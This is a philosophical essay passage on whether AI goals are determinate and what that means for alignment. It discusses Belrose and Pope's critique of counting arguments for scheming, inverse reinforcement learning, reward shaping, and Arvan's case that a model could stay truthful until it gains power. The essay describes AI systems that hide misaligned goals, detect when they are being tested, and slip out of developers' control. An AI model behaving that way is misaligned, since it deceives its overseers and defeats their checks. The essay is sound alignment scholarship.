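Some writers go further than Shah and colleagues and hold that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in a certain pattern. If so, once developers have made a system's behavior safe, no question remains about what its goals really are. This supports deflationism, the view that semantic indeterminacy makes no practical difference to alignment. Other deflationists accept that systems have inner content but argue that slight indeterminacy in it does no harm.

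### Goals as summaries of behavior

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended the behavioral view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 post on the AI Optimists blog. They argued against the fear that AI systems will scheme, meaning that they will hide ulterior goals from their developers until they can act on those goals. In particular, they criticized an attempt to show that scheming is likely by counting possible goals. They also distinguished two views of what a goal is.

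Goal realism is the view that goals are inner causes of a system's behavior. Belrose and Pope illustrate it with a picture that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found in other people's writing about AI, in which a system has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine". If someone changes the goal in the slot, the engine smoothly starts pursuing the new one. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of goals only summarizes patterns in behavior. On this view, a trained system has a bundle of habits that different situations trigger, and observers may find it convenient to sum them up as a goal. A realist would say that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had the goal of going right. For a reductionist, "its goal is to go right" is shorthand for the fact that it runs past coins, through permeable walls and so on.

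Belrose and Pope count Daniel Dennett, Paul and Patricia Churchland and Alex Rosenberg among the philosophers on their side. Rosenberg and the Churchlands hold a more radical position than reductionism about goals requires, since they deny that any mental state, human or otherwise, is truly about anything.

One of their arguments is that a goal slot is inefficient. A system with one has to keep information that might serve any possible goal, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for the goal it actually has. Training a whole network on one task usually gives better results than assembling it from reusable parts, so they do not expect training to produce a slot. This is plausible for an agent that only ever plays CoinRun. It is less plausible for systems trained to take on whatever task a user names, because their developers deliberately accept some inefficiency to get that flexibility.

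Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective, if there were one, might reveal little about behavior. Their example is a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate possible plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's apparent goal is to avoid lawsuits. If the number of plans is very large, however, they expect the system to pick one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than a cunning scheme to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrators into canceling all surgery.

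The example is a good warning against inferring a system's goal from one component, and the critic in the CoinRun network is a real case of this problem. But the example supports a weaker claim than reductionism. Belrose and Pope predicted the endless cleaning by reasoning about how the planner's parts work, which suggests that a system's internals can explain its behavior even when no part of it can be called a goal.

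Their third argument concerns Jerry Fodor's frog. Most of the small black dots that move around a frog's pond are flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots there eats as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies. Fodor asked which of the two a frog is aiming at, and insisted that there must be an answer even if the two always go together. Since natural selection cannot favor one aim over the other when both get the frog the same food, he concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following Rosenberg, think the mistake is assuming that the frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter", and training a network is the same kind of task. They consider this much easier than giving a system exactly the right inner content,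 and add that a system that behaves well in this way is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

The frog example contains two problems. In the first, two frogs behave alike in the pond, but only one snaps at pellets flicked past them in a laboratory. Belrose and Pope seem to have such frogs in mind when they mention proxy goals that would misgeneralize in other circumstances. In the second, a single frog snaps at pellets, and we ask whether it wants a fly and has made a mistake or wants a black dot and has got one. More pellets will not answer that. Under the advice to care only about likely scenarios, the first problem doesn't matter because pellets are rare in ponds, and the second doesn't matter because the answer would not change anything the frog does.

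In a footnote, Belrose and Pope defend the claim that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behavior changes in some possible scenario. They argue that a change of goal with no change of behavior in any scenario would have "zero practical consequences". This argument covers every possible scenario, whereas the argument from the frog covers only the likely ones, and most of the trouble with their position concerns scenarios that are possible but unlikely. They list as open questions which learned patterns will prevail in different kinds of out-of-distribution situation, and how those patterns affect a language model that acts as an agent over a long period.

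### A state with several contents

A person can believe in inner content and still not mind if it is somewhat indeterminate. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, considers the brain state that occurs in a frog after it sees a small dark moving thing and before it snaps. Teleosemantics ties the content of this state to the conditions that helped explain how the state benefited the frog's ancestors. Even if BB-gun pellets trigger the state, the presence of a pellet is not such a condition, because swallowing pellets never helped a frog. But three other conditions qualify: a small dark moving thing is at a certain spot, a fly is there, and food is there. The ancestors tracked dark things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food, so the full explanation of their success includes all three.

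Theorists who want a single content have to pick one of these, and every choice involves a trade-off. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, always at a small dark moving thing, and 80 of these things are edible flies. If the frog's internal state means "small dark moving thing", it is correct all 100 times, but in 20 of those cases the frog gets no meal. If it means "food", it is wrong 20 times, but the frog gets a meal whenever the state is correct.

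Bergman proposes not choosing among the candidate contents of the frog's state, which he compares to the word "bald". No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it is clearly wrong to call a man with a full head of hair bald, or an electron. People can communicate with such words because their indeterminacy has limits. Kripke's sceptic, in contrast, rules out no future use of a word, which would make meaning impossible. Bergman argues that the indeterminacy of the frog's state is also limited, because its candidate contents form a short, orderly list. He imagines a sentence that is indeterminate in the same way, between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". A talking frog that heard this sentence could still act on it.

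So far this shows only that a theory of content could tolerate some indeterminacy. Bergman thinks the indeterminacy is real because experts disagree even about which content a correct theory should give the frog. He suggests that the frog's state has several contents at once and that the experts are disputing which one to call "the content". Their disagreement is modest evidence, since experts also disagree about questions that have answers. His stronger point is that someone who lists all the candidates without picking one has left out no fact about the frog. She can still use "fly" to explain why snapping benefits the frog, and "small dark moving thing" to explain what the frog can and cannot tell apart.

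Bergman expects indeterminacy to shrink as a creature's thinking becomes richer. Suppose a frog could learn to ignore dark things that follow the pop of a BB gun, and so ate fewer pellets. If its state meant "small dark moving thing", learning would have made the frog worse at registering the truth, which seems odd when it now feeds more successfully. It seems better to say that the state meant "fly" or "food" all along. Bergman reports Peter Schulte's reply that the content may instead have changed as the frog learned. If Bergman is right, an AI system that can detect and use the same fact in many ways may have states with more definite contents than a frog's.

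This is hard to apply to alignment, mainly because Bergman considers only states that describe the world. He explicitly sets aside desires and other states that direct action, which would include goals. He also asks whether indeterminacy harms a theory of content or the creature that has the state, not whether it harms anyone who relies on the creature. Suppose a farmer keeps the frog to clear flies from a barn whose air is full of soot. The frog will waste time snapping at the soot, and that behavior is enough to explain the farmer's disappointment, whatever the frog was aiming at.

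### The dilemma

Deflationists can generalize from the barn. Take any two goals that someone might attribute to the same system.

- Divergence: If the two goals lead to different behavior in some situation that the system will meet, the developers face ordinary underdetermination. There is a fact about what the system will do there, and they do not know it.
- Agreement: If the two goals never lead to different behavior in any situation that the system will meet, nothing that happens depends on which goal it has, or on whether there is a fact about which.
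- Conclusion: Every pair of goals falls under divergence or agreement, so semantic indeterminacy never adds a practical problem to the one that underdetermination already poses.

In CoinRun, the goals "coin" and "right" lead to different behavior as soon as someone moves the coin. But "right" and the artificial goal "right, then coin" lead to the same behavior as long as every level ends after 1,000 steps. There may well be a fact about which of those two goals an agent has, so some cases of underdetermination, like some cases of indeterminacy, are harmless because the candidate goals lead to the same behavior.

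Since a goal leads to behavior only in combination with beliefs, the premises have to compare combinations of the two. For the delivery robot, "seeks docks but mistakes green lamps for them" and "seeks green lamps" agree on what the robot will do. The deflationist advises the hotel to worry about the robot's trips to the fire exit, not about which combination explains them.

### Rewards that differ only on paper

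Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make almost the same distinction mathematically. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function. The observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, meaning that it maximizes the total future reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Many reward functions usually fit what the observer sees.

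Representational unidentifiability is the part of this uncertainty that comes from notation. Two reward functions are behaviorally equivalent if they make the same behavior optimal in every environment with the same states. Amin and Singh prove that, when rewards depend only on the agent's state, two functions are equivalent exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. They also include the special case of an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Anything such an agent does is optimal, so no amount of observation can rule out that an agent is indifferent.

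Experimental unidentifiability comes from not having seen the agent in enough environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

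An experimenter who could build any environment would need few experiments. She would first have the agent choose between pairs of states to find the ones it values most and least. She would then offer it a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until she had estimated that state's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept. Real experimenters have less freedom to choose the environment. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with rewards of up to 10, even Amin and Singh's best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

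Doubling CoinRun's reward for the coin from 10 to 20 is a purely representational change. It doubles the expected total reward for every course of action in every level, so whatever was best remains best. Adding a constant reward at each time step can change what is best, because CoinRun levels end. An agent that also received 1 point per time step until the end of the level could do better by delaying before it took the coin. In Amin and Singh's setting, the agent receives the constant forever, whatever it does, so it has no reason to delay. Replacing a reward for getting the coin with a reward for going right is not a representational change, because the two rewards make different actions optimal once the coin lies somewhere other than the right-hand end. Training lacked the experiment that would distinguish them, a level with the coin in a new place.

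Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another family of changes that leave optimal behavior alone, known as potential-based reward shaping. Developers use it to give an agent hints during training. They choose a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with 0 for any state that ends the task. Let *R(s, a, s′)* be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The shaped reward is

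*R′(s, a, s′)* = *R(s, a, s′)* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

A small example level has three positions in a row, called Start, Middle and Coin. The agent can step left or right, and when it reaches Coin, it receives a reward of 10 and the level ends. In this example, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 5 at Middle and 0 at the other two positions.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
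| Middle to Start | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Middle to Coin | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |

Suppose the agent is at Middle. Under the original reward, going straight to the coin is worth 10, and going back to Start first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Under the shaped reward, going straight to the coin is worth 5, and the detour is worth −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.1. Both values fall by 5, the potential of Middle, so the agent should still go straight to the coin. The same happens in larger environments because the potential an agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving, so the value of every route from a given state falls by that state's potential.

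*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Ng and colleagues showed more generally that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive linear rescaling may alter which behavior is optimal.

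Shaped rewards are not equivalent under Amin and Singh's theorem, because it covers only rewards that depend on a single state, and a shaped reward also depends on the agent's previous state. So which differences between reward functions are merely notational depends on the kind of reward function one allows.

These results concern optimal behavior, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. Two developers who use equivalent rewards could therefore train agents that behave differently in new situations. A deflationist can accept this because she compares the trained agents' behavior, not the rewards used to train them.

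Semantic indeterminacy does not fit neatly into either of Amin and Singh's categories. A reward for catching flies and a reward for catching small dark things are not behaviorally equivalent, since an optimal fly-catcher would leave pellets alone. The two descriptions of Fodor's frog predict the same behavior only because the fly description adds a mistaken belief, and Amin and Singh assume an agent that makes no mistakes. Their mathematics therefore makes the dilemma exact only for goals by themselves. When goals are combined with beliefs, the deflationist has to rely on the agreement premise without that support.

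### Situations nobody planned for

Both premises refer to the situations that a system *will meet*, and no developer has a list of those. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless when every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. They also show that a change of environment can easily break this condition.

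Suppose that, in training, stepping onto a certain ledge takes a robot to a bridge half the time and into a pit half the time. One reward function gives 10 for the bridge and 0 for the pit, and another gives 0 for the bridge and 10 for the pit. The average reward for the step is 5 under both functions, so a method that learns only from such averages cannot distinguish them, and in training the difference doesn't matter. Then rain makes the ledge slippery, and the robot falls into the pit nine times out of ten. The average reward for the step is now 1 under the first function and 9 under the second.

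Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still give any average reward to an action whose consequences differ between training and use. The theorem applies to methods that learn a reward function from data, and it requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. It concerns only what the data rule out, so the learning method's inductive bias may still favor the sensible reward function.

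A system also influences which situations it encounters. The CoinRun agent that runs past a coin may spend the rest of the level jumping against a wall, where a coin-seeker would have no reason to stay. The delivery robot that follows a green lamp ends up at a fire exit, and perhaps on the street. Watching a well-behaved agent reveals little about the reward in such places. Skalse and colleagues found that if an observer sees only the paths an optimal agent takes, the data put almost no constraint on the reward in places the agent never visits, except that it cannot be high enough to make going there worthwhile.

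The word "likely" causes a further problem, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a system handles ten million requests a day and behaves badly on one in a million, which is ten times a day. If nine of those failures each waste a user's afternoon and the tenth lets the system escape its developers' control, its good behavior on the other requests doesn't make up for the harm.

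### A wider slogan

The deflationist can reply that these are all reasons to worry about generalization, not meaning. The rain, the fire exit and the disastrous request are cases where candidate goals lead to different behavior, which is what the divergence premise is about. Suppose an infallible oracle announced that the frog's state means "fly". The farmer would still have to find out whether the frog snaps at soot, since a frog with that state might mistake soot for a fly. If he already knew what the frog would do in every circumstance, the oracle's announcement would not affect any plan he could make. Even if a frog that wants flies would eventually learn to ignore soot, as a critic may object, that would be another difference in behavior that the farmer could test for.

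This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves the agreement premise with much less to do.

Doubling or shaping a reward provably never changes optimal behavior. For "right" and "right, then coin", only a rule of the game guarantees the same behavior, and someone could change that rule. In most other cases, the claim that a system will never meet a situation where its possible goals call for different behavior is a forecast. Developers have to make it without knowing exactly what the system will do or what situations that will lead to.

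The slogan "good behavior on the deployment distribution" therefore has to cover more than its wording suggests. Ordinary training seeks weights that give a high average reward over a fixed range of situations *D*. The wider slogan asks for weights *w* that give a low value of

*H(w)* = the average of *h(s, a(w, s))* over situations *s* drawn from *D*ʷ

Here *h* is the harm that an action does in a situation, and *D*ʷ is the deployment distribution for a system with weights *w*. The distribution includes situations that the system itself brings about and those that arise after its surroundings change. A rare disaster can dominate this average if it is bad enough, and a developer who considers some harms unacceptable at any frequency would add a limit on the worst case. As a deflationist would expect, the formula doesn't refer to the content of the system's goal. However, measuring *h* may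 require some reference to content if the harms include dishonesty.

Carlsmith adopts a similar standard in an essay in his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", where he asks whether AI systems with strange, inhuman motivations could still be safe. He calls an input dangerous if it gives a system an opportunity to go rogue, such as by resisting shutdown. He requires only that the motivations produce safe behavior on any dangerous inputs "that the AI is in fact exposed to". This includes unlikely inputs if they occur. It also makes safety relative to an environment and a level of capability, so developers can pursue it partly by restricting what a system can do.

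Carlsmith compares such systems to image classifiers. These make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training distribution. He does not think this is a full answer, because strange motivations make it harder for people to predict what a system will do in a new case, and developers may have to get the prediction right on the first try that matters for safety.

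The wider slogan weakens one of Belrose and Pope's claims. They argued that training a system is much easier than giving it precisely the right inner content, because training has to deal only with likely scenarios. A standard that also covers unlikely scenarios, and scenarios the system itself creates, comes much closer to requiring good behavior in every situation the system could reach. Meeting that standard may still be easier than giving the system precisely the right inner content, but that claim needs a separate argument.

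The deflationist also assumes that there is always a fact about what a system would do, whether or not there is a fact about what it wants. This is hard to deny for a network with fixed weights. The CoinRun network computes a probability for every action given any screen, even one from a game that nobody has written yet.

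## The case that unfixed goals are a further problem

To answer the deflationist, a critic has to find a problem beyond ordinary ignorance about a system's behavior. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, appears to offer one. He argues, drawing partly on Kripke's argument about "plus", that no amount of research could show an AI system to be aligned. For each step of his argument, we can ask whether it requires there to be no fact of the matter or only that we lack evidence.

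### Truthful until midnight

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) starts from the size of large language models, which are networks trained on vast amounts of text. He says ChatGPT has around 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion weights. Users can type anything into it, so he calls the number of possible prompts uncountable and the number of functions it could learn infinite for all practical purposes. In fact, the number of prompts of any given length is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 pieces each. But nobody could test them all, so this makes little difference to his argument.

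He then argues that any evidence about a model comes from a tiny, unrepresentative part of this range. No language model has held power over humanity, so no test has shown what one would do with it. Researchers can have a model simulate control of critical infrastructure and hope that the results carry over. So far, the argument relies only on missing evidence.

Arvan then compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both fit all the data from before that date. The date has since passed without any model gaining such power, but the example works equally well with a later one. So for each aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well.

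This example works like quus, except that the divergence comes after a certain time, and the pattern is older than Kripke's book. Nelson Goodman posed it in 1955 as the new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Goodman asked why people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, when the same evidence supports expecting them to be grue. The riddle is hard, but there is a fact about the color of those emeralds, and likewise about whether the model will lie once it has power. Anyone who waits can learn both facts. Arvan's complaint is that people will learn the one about the model too late, which is a complaint about evidence.

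Looking inside the network may not let developers avoid the wait. Anthropic isolated millions of concepts in one of its Claude models, but Arvan denies that this amounts to mapping the model's mind. Researchers have to interpret what they find largely by observing it, so a state they label "honesty" after a finite number of observations might equally deserve the label "honesty until midnight".

This step could rely on either kind of gap. On the weaker reading, the weights already determine whether the state will play a different role after midnight, but researchers have not yet worked it out. On the stronger reading, even someone who knew how the state responds to every possible input could not point to anything that makes it stand for honesty. Only the stronger reading would trouble a deflationist. Arvan's full paper, in *AI & Society*, cites Kripke's paradox, but its conclusion is about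 what researchers can reliably *infer*, and the weaker reading is enough to support that. In the Scientific American article, he writes that we can never know whether models "have learned" misaligned interpretations of their goals until they misbehave, which presupposes that there is a fact about what they have learned.

Developers can catch some of the time-limited functions that Arvan regards as beyond testing by giving the model a false date and observing its behavior. A network with fixed weights can track time only through its input, so its behavior can change at midnight only if something in the input indicates midnight. The test isn't conclusive, since a capable model may detect that the date is false. Arvan also warns that a model may later learn misaligned concepts. That is a real danger for a system that keeps learning, but it is a different problem from uncertainty about a system's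 present function.

In his last step, Arvan says that models can tell when someone is testing them, and that the best strategy for a system with a misaligned goal is to hide it. If so, developers' evidence is unreliable as well as scarce. This is an empirical claim about how models behave, and again it doesn't require their goals to be indeterminate.

Arvan concludes that societies will have to control AI systems as they control people, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behavior. But deterrence also depends on predicting how the systems will respond. Any record of a deterrent working fits the hypothesis "respond to the threat of punishment until midnight" as well as it fits "respond to the threat of punishment". If rival hypotheses like this defeat every safety test, the same objection applies to Arvan's remedy.

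If the infinitely many alternatives that fit the evidence made alignment impossible, they would make physics impossible too. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, compares the problem to gravity. Every observation so far fits a theory on which gravity stops next year, another on which it stops the year after, and so on. The questioner thinks it is safe in practice to prefer simple explanations of nature but not of language models, because learning algorithms can have complex consequences that nobody intended. A commenter answers that engineers have better tools than testing. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design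 meets its specification.

The reply shows that we can sometimes establish that a system works as intended even when we can't test it enough. This helps less with alignment than with arithmetic, because division has an exact specification and "tell humans the truth" does not. The commenter also admits that aligning a superhuman system is much harder. Arvan's argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that testing *alone* cannot establish alignment.

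### From many to probable

Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence we gather. The existence of infinitely many misaligned functions doesn't imply this. Suppose an investigator gives "always tell the truth" a starting probability of 0.9. She gives "tell the truth for one year, then lie" 0.05, the two-year version 0.025, and each later version half the probability of the one before. The infinitely many rules that eventually lie then have a total probability of 0.1. If the model is still truthful after a year, the first of these rules is ruled out, and the probability of "always tell the truth" rises to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

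The numbers are invented, and an investigator who starts with 0.1 for the truthful rule will get a much more pessimistic answer. The passing years also wouldn't be evidence against a rule that takes effect when an opportunity arises instead of on a set date. But we can't conclude anything from the length of the list until someone assigns probabilities to its members, and they can't all get the same positive probability, because infinitely many of those would add up to more than 1.

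The same step from "many" to "probable" underlies the dispute over scheming. According to the counting argument in Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal and still earn high reward by playing along. The argument concludes that there are in this sense more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. In their AI Optimists post, Belrose and Pope reply with a parody that uses the same reasoning to conclude that neural networks never generalize.

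Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function from pairs to sums can give any of the 19,999 answers to each pair, so there are

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

functions in all. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those leaves

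19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions that get every training problem right. Almost all of them give nonsense for the remaining pairs. The share that gets more than half of the other problems right was too small for the mathematical software that Belrose and Pope tried. If training picked among these functions evenly, the network would have had no real chance of learning to add, and yet it did generalize to problems it had not seen.

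Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the nonsensical functions. The researchers rewarded a classifier for failing on a separate set of examples, which produced networks with nearly perfect training scores but less than 53% accuracy on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Many of these networks had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training somehow missed these abundant bad solutions and ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on the test data.

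The parody defeats any argument that relies on bare counting, including Arvan's. But its evidence comes mostly from testing the adding network on sums of numbers with up to four digits, the same range it was trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) tested models on longer numbers. The models were nearly perfect at addition up to the lengths they had met in training, but their accuracy collapsed beyond them. The paper also examined six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range, some by a good deal, but none eliminated the sharp drop. Adding digits makes the problem larger without changing the rule, so a system that had learned the rule should at worst get gradually less reliable, as a person does with a very long sum.

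Networks can therefore pass Belrose and Pope's test and still compute something rather like quus. This is a problem for anyone who treats success in training as a guide to wholly new situations. But it doesn't show that there is no fact about what the networks do in those situations, since Barman and colleagues found out what their models do with long numbers by testing them.

Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor any. The principle would mislead us about a tumbling die, which can point in any direction but almost never comes to rest on a corner. It also gives different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't," every event has a probability of one half. The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to rescue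 the principle by limiting it to the variables that explain the others. This is why goal slots matter so much to Belrose and Pope. If a goal in a slot explained everything a system does, Huemer's version would permit counting goals but not behaviors, and the parody would no longer parallel the counting argument.

A LessWrong reviewer accepted the post's main point and thought simplicity was the remedy. Training favors simple functions, which explains why networks learn to add, so the reviewer expected it to favor simple goals over a random pick from an enormous list. This did not reassure the reviewer, because the simplest goal that fits the training data may not be the one the developers want.

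According to a reply in the discussion, which credits part of the idea to the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, counting and simplicity don't compete. If a network's weights amount to 40 bits, a rule that requires specific values for 10 of them leaves 30 free, so 2³⁰ settings of the weights produce it. Only 2²⁰ settings, about a thousand times fewer, produce a rule that requires specific values for 20. Counting *settings* instead of functions thus favors simple rules and correctly predicts that networks generalize.

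The commenter argues that misaligned goals can outnumber aligned ones on this count too. "The goal is helpfulness" takes more bits to specify than "the goal is" followed by whatever the leftover bits spell, and those bits are more likely to spell something like "aardvark" or "abacus" than "helpfulness". Training would not remove these goals, since a capable schemer with any of them would give the right answers in training. The commenter concedes that such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and that the counting argument has little force unless there are other grounds for taking scheming seriously. A system that tracks both the truth and its cover story also has to compute more, which is some evidence against scheming.

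Another participant maintained that the misaligned generalizations vastly outweigh the intended one on any reasonable account of which generalizations networks tend to learn. The obvious reply is that in CoinRun, adding a few training levels with the coin in a random place largely fixed the problem, even though astronomically many strange rules fit those levels too. Anyone who argues that developers never get the generalization they want would also have to explain why image classifiers work, and why chat assistants follow instructions in languages in which nobody trained them to do so.

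Neither side can settle how much weight a misaligned rule deserves by reasoning about lists of possible rules. The answer depends on the training method's inductive bias, which is an empirical question, and on whether the system is capable enough to scheme. The two sides don't disagree about missing facts, since both assume that training gives the network one particular set of tendencies.

### Simple in which vocabulary?

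Anyone who appeals to simplicity has to measure it in some vocabulary. *Law without law (2017)*, which approaches physics through information theory, discusses a yes-or-no rule that reverses its answers after a point *N*. In that paper's setting, a rule with a shorter description tends to have fewer exceptions in total once it has held for a while. The reversing rule usually has the longer description because it has to mention *N*, and most large numbers have long descriptions. This supports the investigator who favored the truthful rule from the start.

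Goodman anticipated this move. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports his view that what counts as simple depends on the language one speaks. People who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen after it". To them, "all emeralds are green" would seem the less simple claim because its definition would include a date.

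Neural networks are a more worrying candidate for grue-like categories than human grue-speakers, whom nobody has met. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies Goodman's riddle to patterns in images that deep networks can exploit and people ignore. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, perhaps through an accident of history. If some of the networks' patterns support prediction and control better than our own categories do, a pragmatist has reason to follow them. Whether or not they do, what is simple for a network may differ from what is simple in English, and the network's categories may differ from ours. The agents in the colored mazes were a small example, since "bright in the green grid" fitted some of them better than "yellow" did.

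### Neither coin nor right

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take this possibility much further. In their 2021 book, *Making AI Intelligible*, they applied externalist theories of meaning to AI systems. On these theories, what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Several of the theories fit human beings too closely, so in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever consider that AI systems may have alien contents, which no human word or thought shares.

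Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic data, and identifies one crucial factor. It points to some instances: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a known disease. It could also cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have, so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

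In that example we at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, but in their second example we don't know even that. A map-making system is free to improve its own methods and drifts toward stranger projections and symbols, until its maps mix space, time and politics in ways no person can follow. The problem remains even when a system writes fluent English. If it prints "Lucie is high risk", we still need a contested theory of meaning to conclude that its output *means* that Lucie is high risk.

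Quine's linguist would presumably try to translate, but Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why she might fail. First, none of her categories may divide things as the system does. Second, her method requires a subject with beliefs and desires, and Cappelen and Dever think that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only distant analogues of beliefs. The second reason is awkward for anyone who wants to use their proposal in an argument about goals, because it suggests that the systems have no goals at all.

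For CoinRun, the proposal would mean that neither "coin" nor "right" correctly describes what the agent pursues. Perhaps some internal state tracks a combination of edges, colors and open space that always led to the coin in the training levels. That combination might cover most right-hand ends, some bare walls and the occasional coin, and English might have no word for it. A researcher who used more careful testing to choose between "coin" and "right" would then be choosing between two false answers. No experiment has established that the CoinRun agent has such a state. Cappelen and Dever describe much of their discussion as exploratory and argue mainly that alien content is *possible*.

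Alien content can still be determinate. If the CoinRun agent pursues that nameless combination, there is a fact about what it pursues, and people only lack a word for it, which they could in principle coin. Cappelen and Dever call this integration, where people start using the system's category themselves, much as a patient uses a doctor's term without being able to define it. Their other suggestion, bridging, is to find a human content close enough to the alien one to be useful. Bridging seems much less safe for alignment than for conversation, because "go right" may closely approximate the agent's goal in every level anyone has played and then fail badly in the next.

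Alien content can lead to real indeterminacy when combined with alien metasemantics, the other half of their title. Metasemantics is the study of which facts give a state or symbol its meaning. For human speakers, the candidates include what caused a word's use and how a community applies it. An AI system's meanings might depend on quite different facts, which would make its metasemantics alien. Eklund, who takes up their work, rightly treats alien content and alien metasemantics as separate topics, since a system could acquire strange content in an ordinary way. But if one theory of meaning gives a state the content "coin", another gives it "right" and a third gives it something nameless, and nothing about the system makes one theory the correct one for it, then no fact would settle what the system pursues.

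Barman and colleagues make this easier to believe by contrasting people, whom others keep correcting, with models, which at test time face only a benchmark. On Kripke's own answer to his sceptic, "125" is correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members, who would correct anyone who said "5", now or later. A benchmark is a fixed record of judgments about particular cases, so it can't correct a model on cases that nobody has judged. Training is arguably a long course of correction too, and developers go on to correct later versions, but these corrections cover only what the trainers thought of. In CoinRun, they never covered a coin in the middle of the level.

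### The premises

Arvan gives a reason why testing runs out, and Kripke, Quine, and Cappelen and Dever give reasons to doubt that developers can replace it with a true statement of the system's goal. Together these yield an argument that does not reduce to ordinary ignorance, or at least does not do so openly:

1. A forecast of what an AI system will do in a new situation rests on attributing a goal to the system.
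2. Attributing a goal supports such a forecast only if some fact makes the attribution true.
3. No fact makes it true that the system has one of the candidate goals and not another.
4. Therefore, forecasts of what the system will do in new situations have no basis.

If the indeterminacy argument is sound, more evidence won't identify the system's goal, because the system has no fixed goal to identify. Its out-of-distribution behavior would also be unpredictable in principle.

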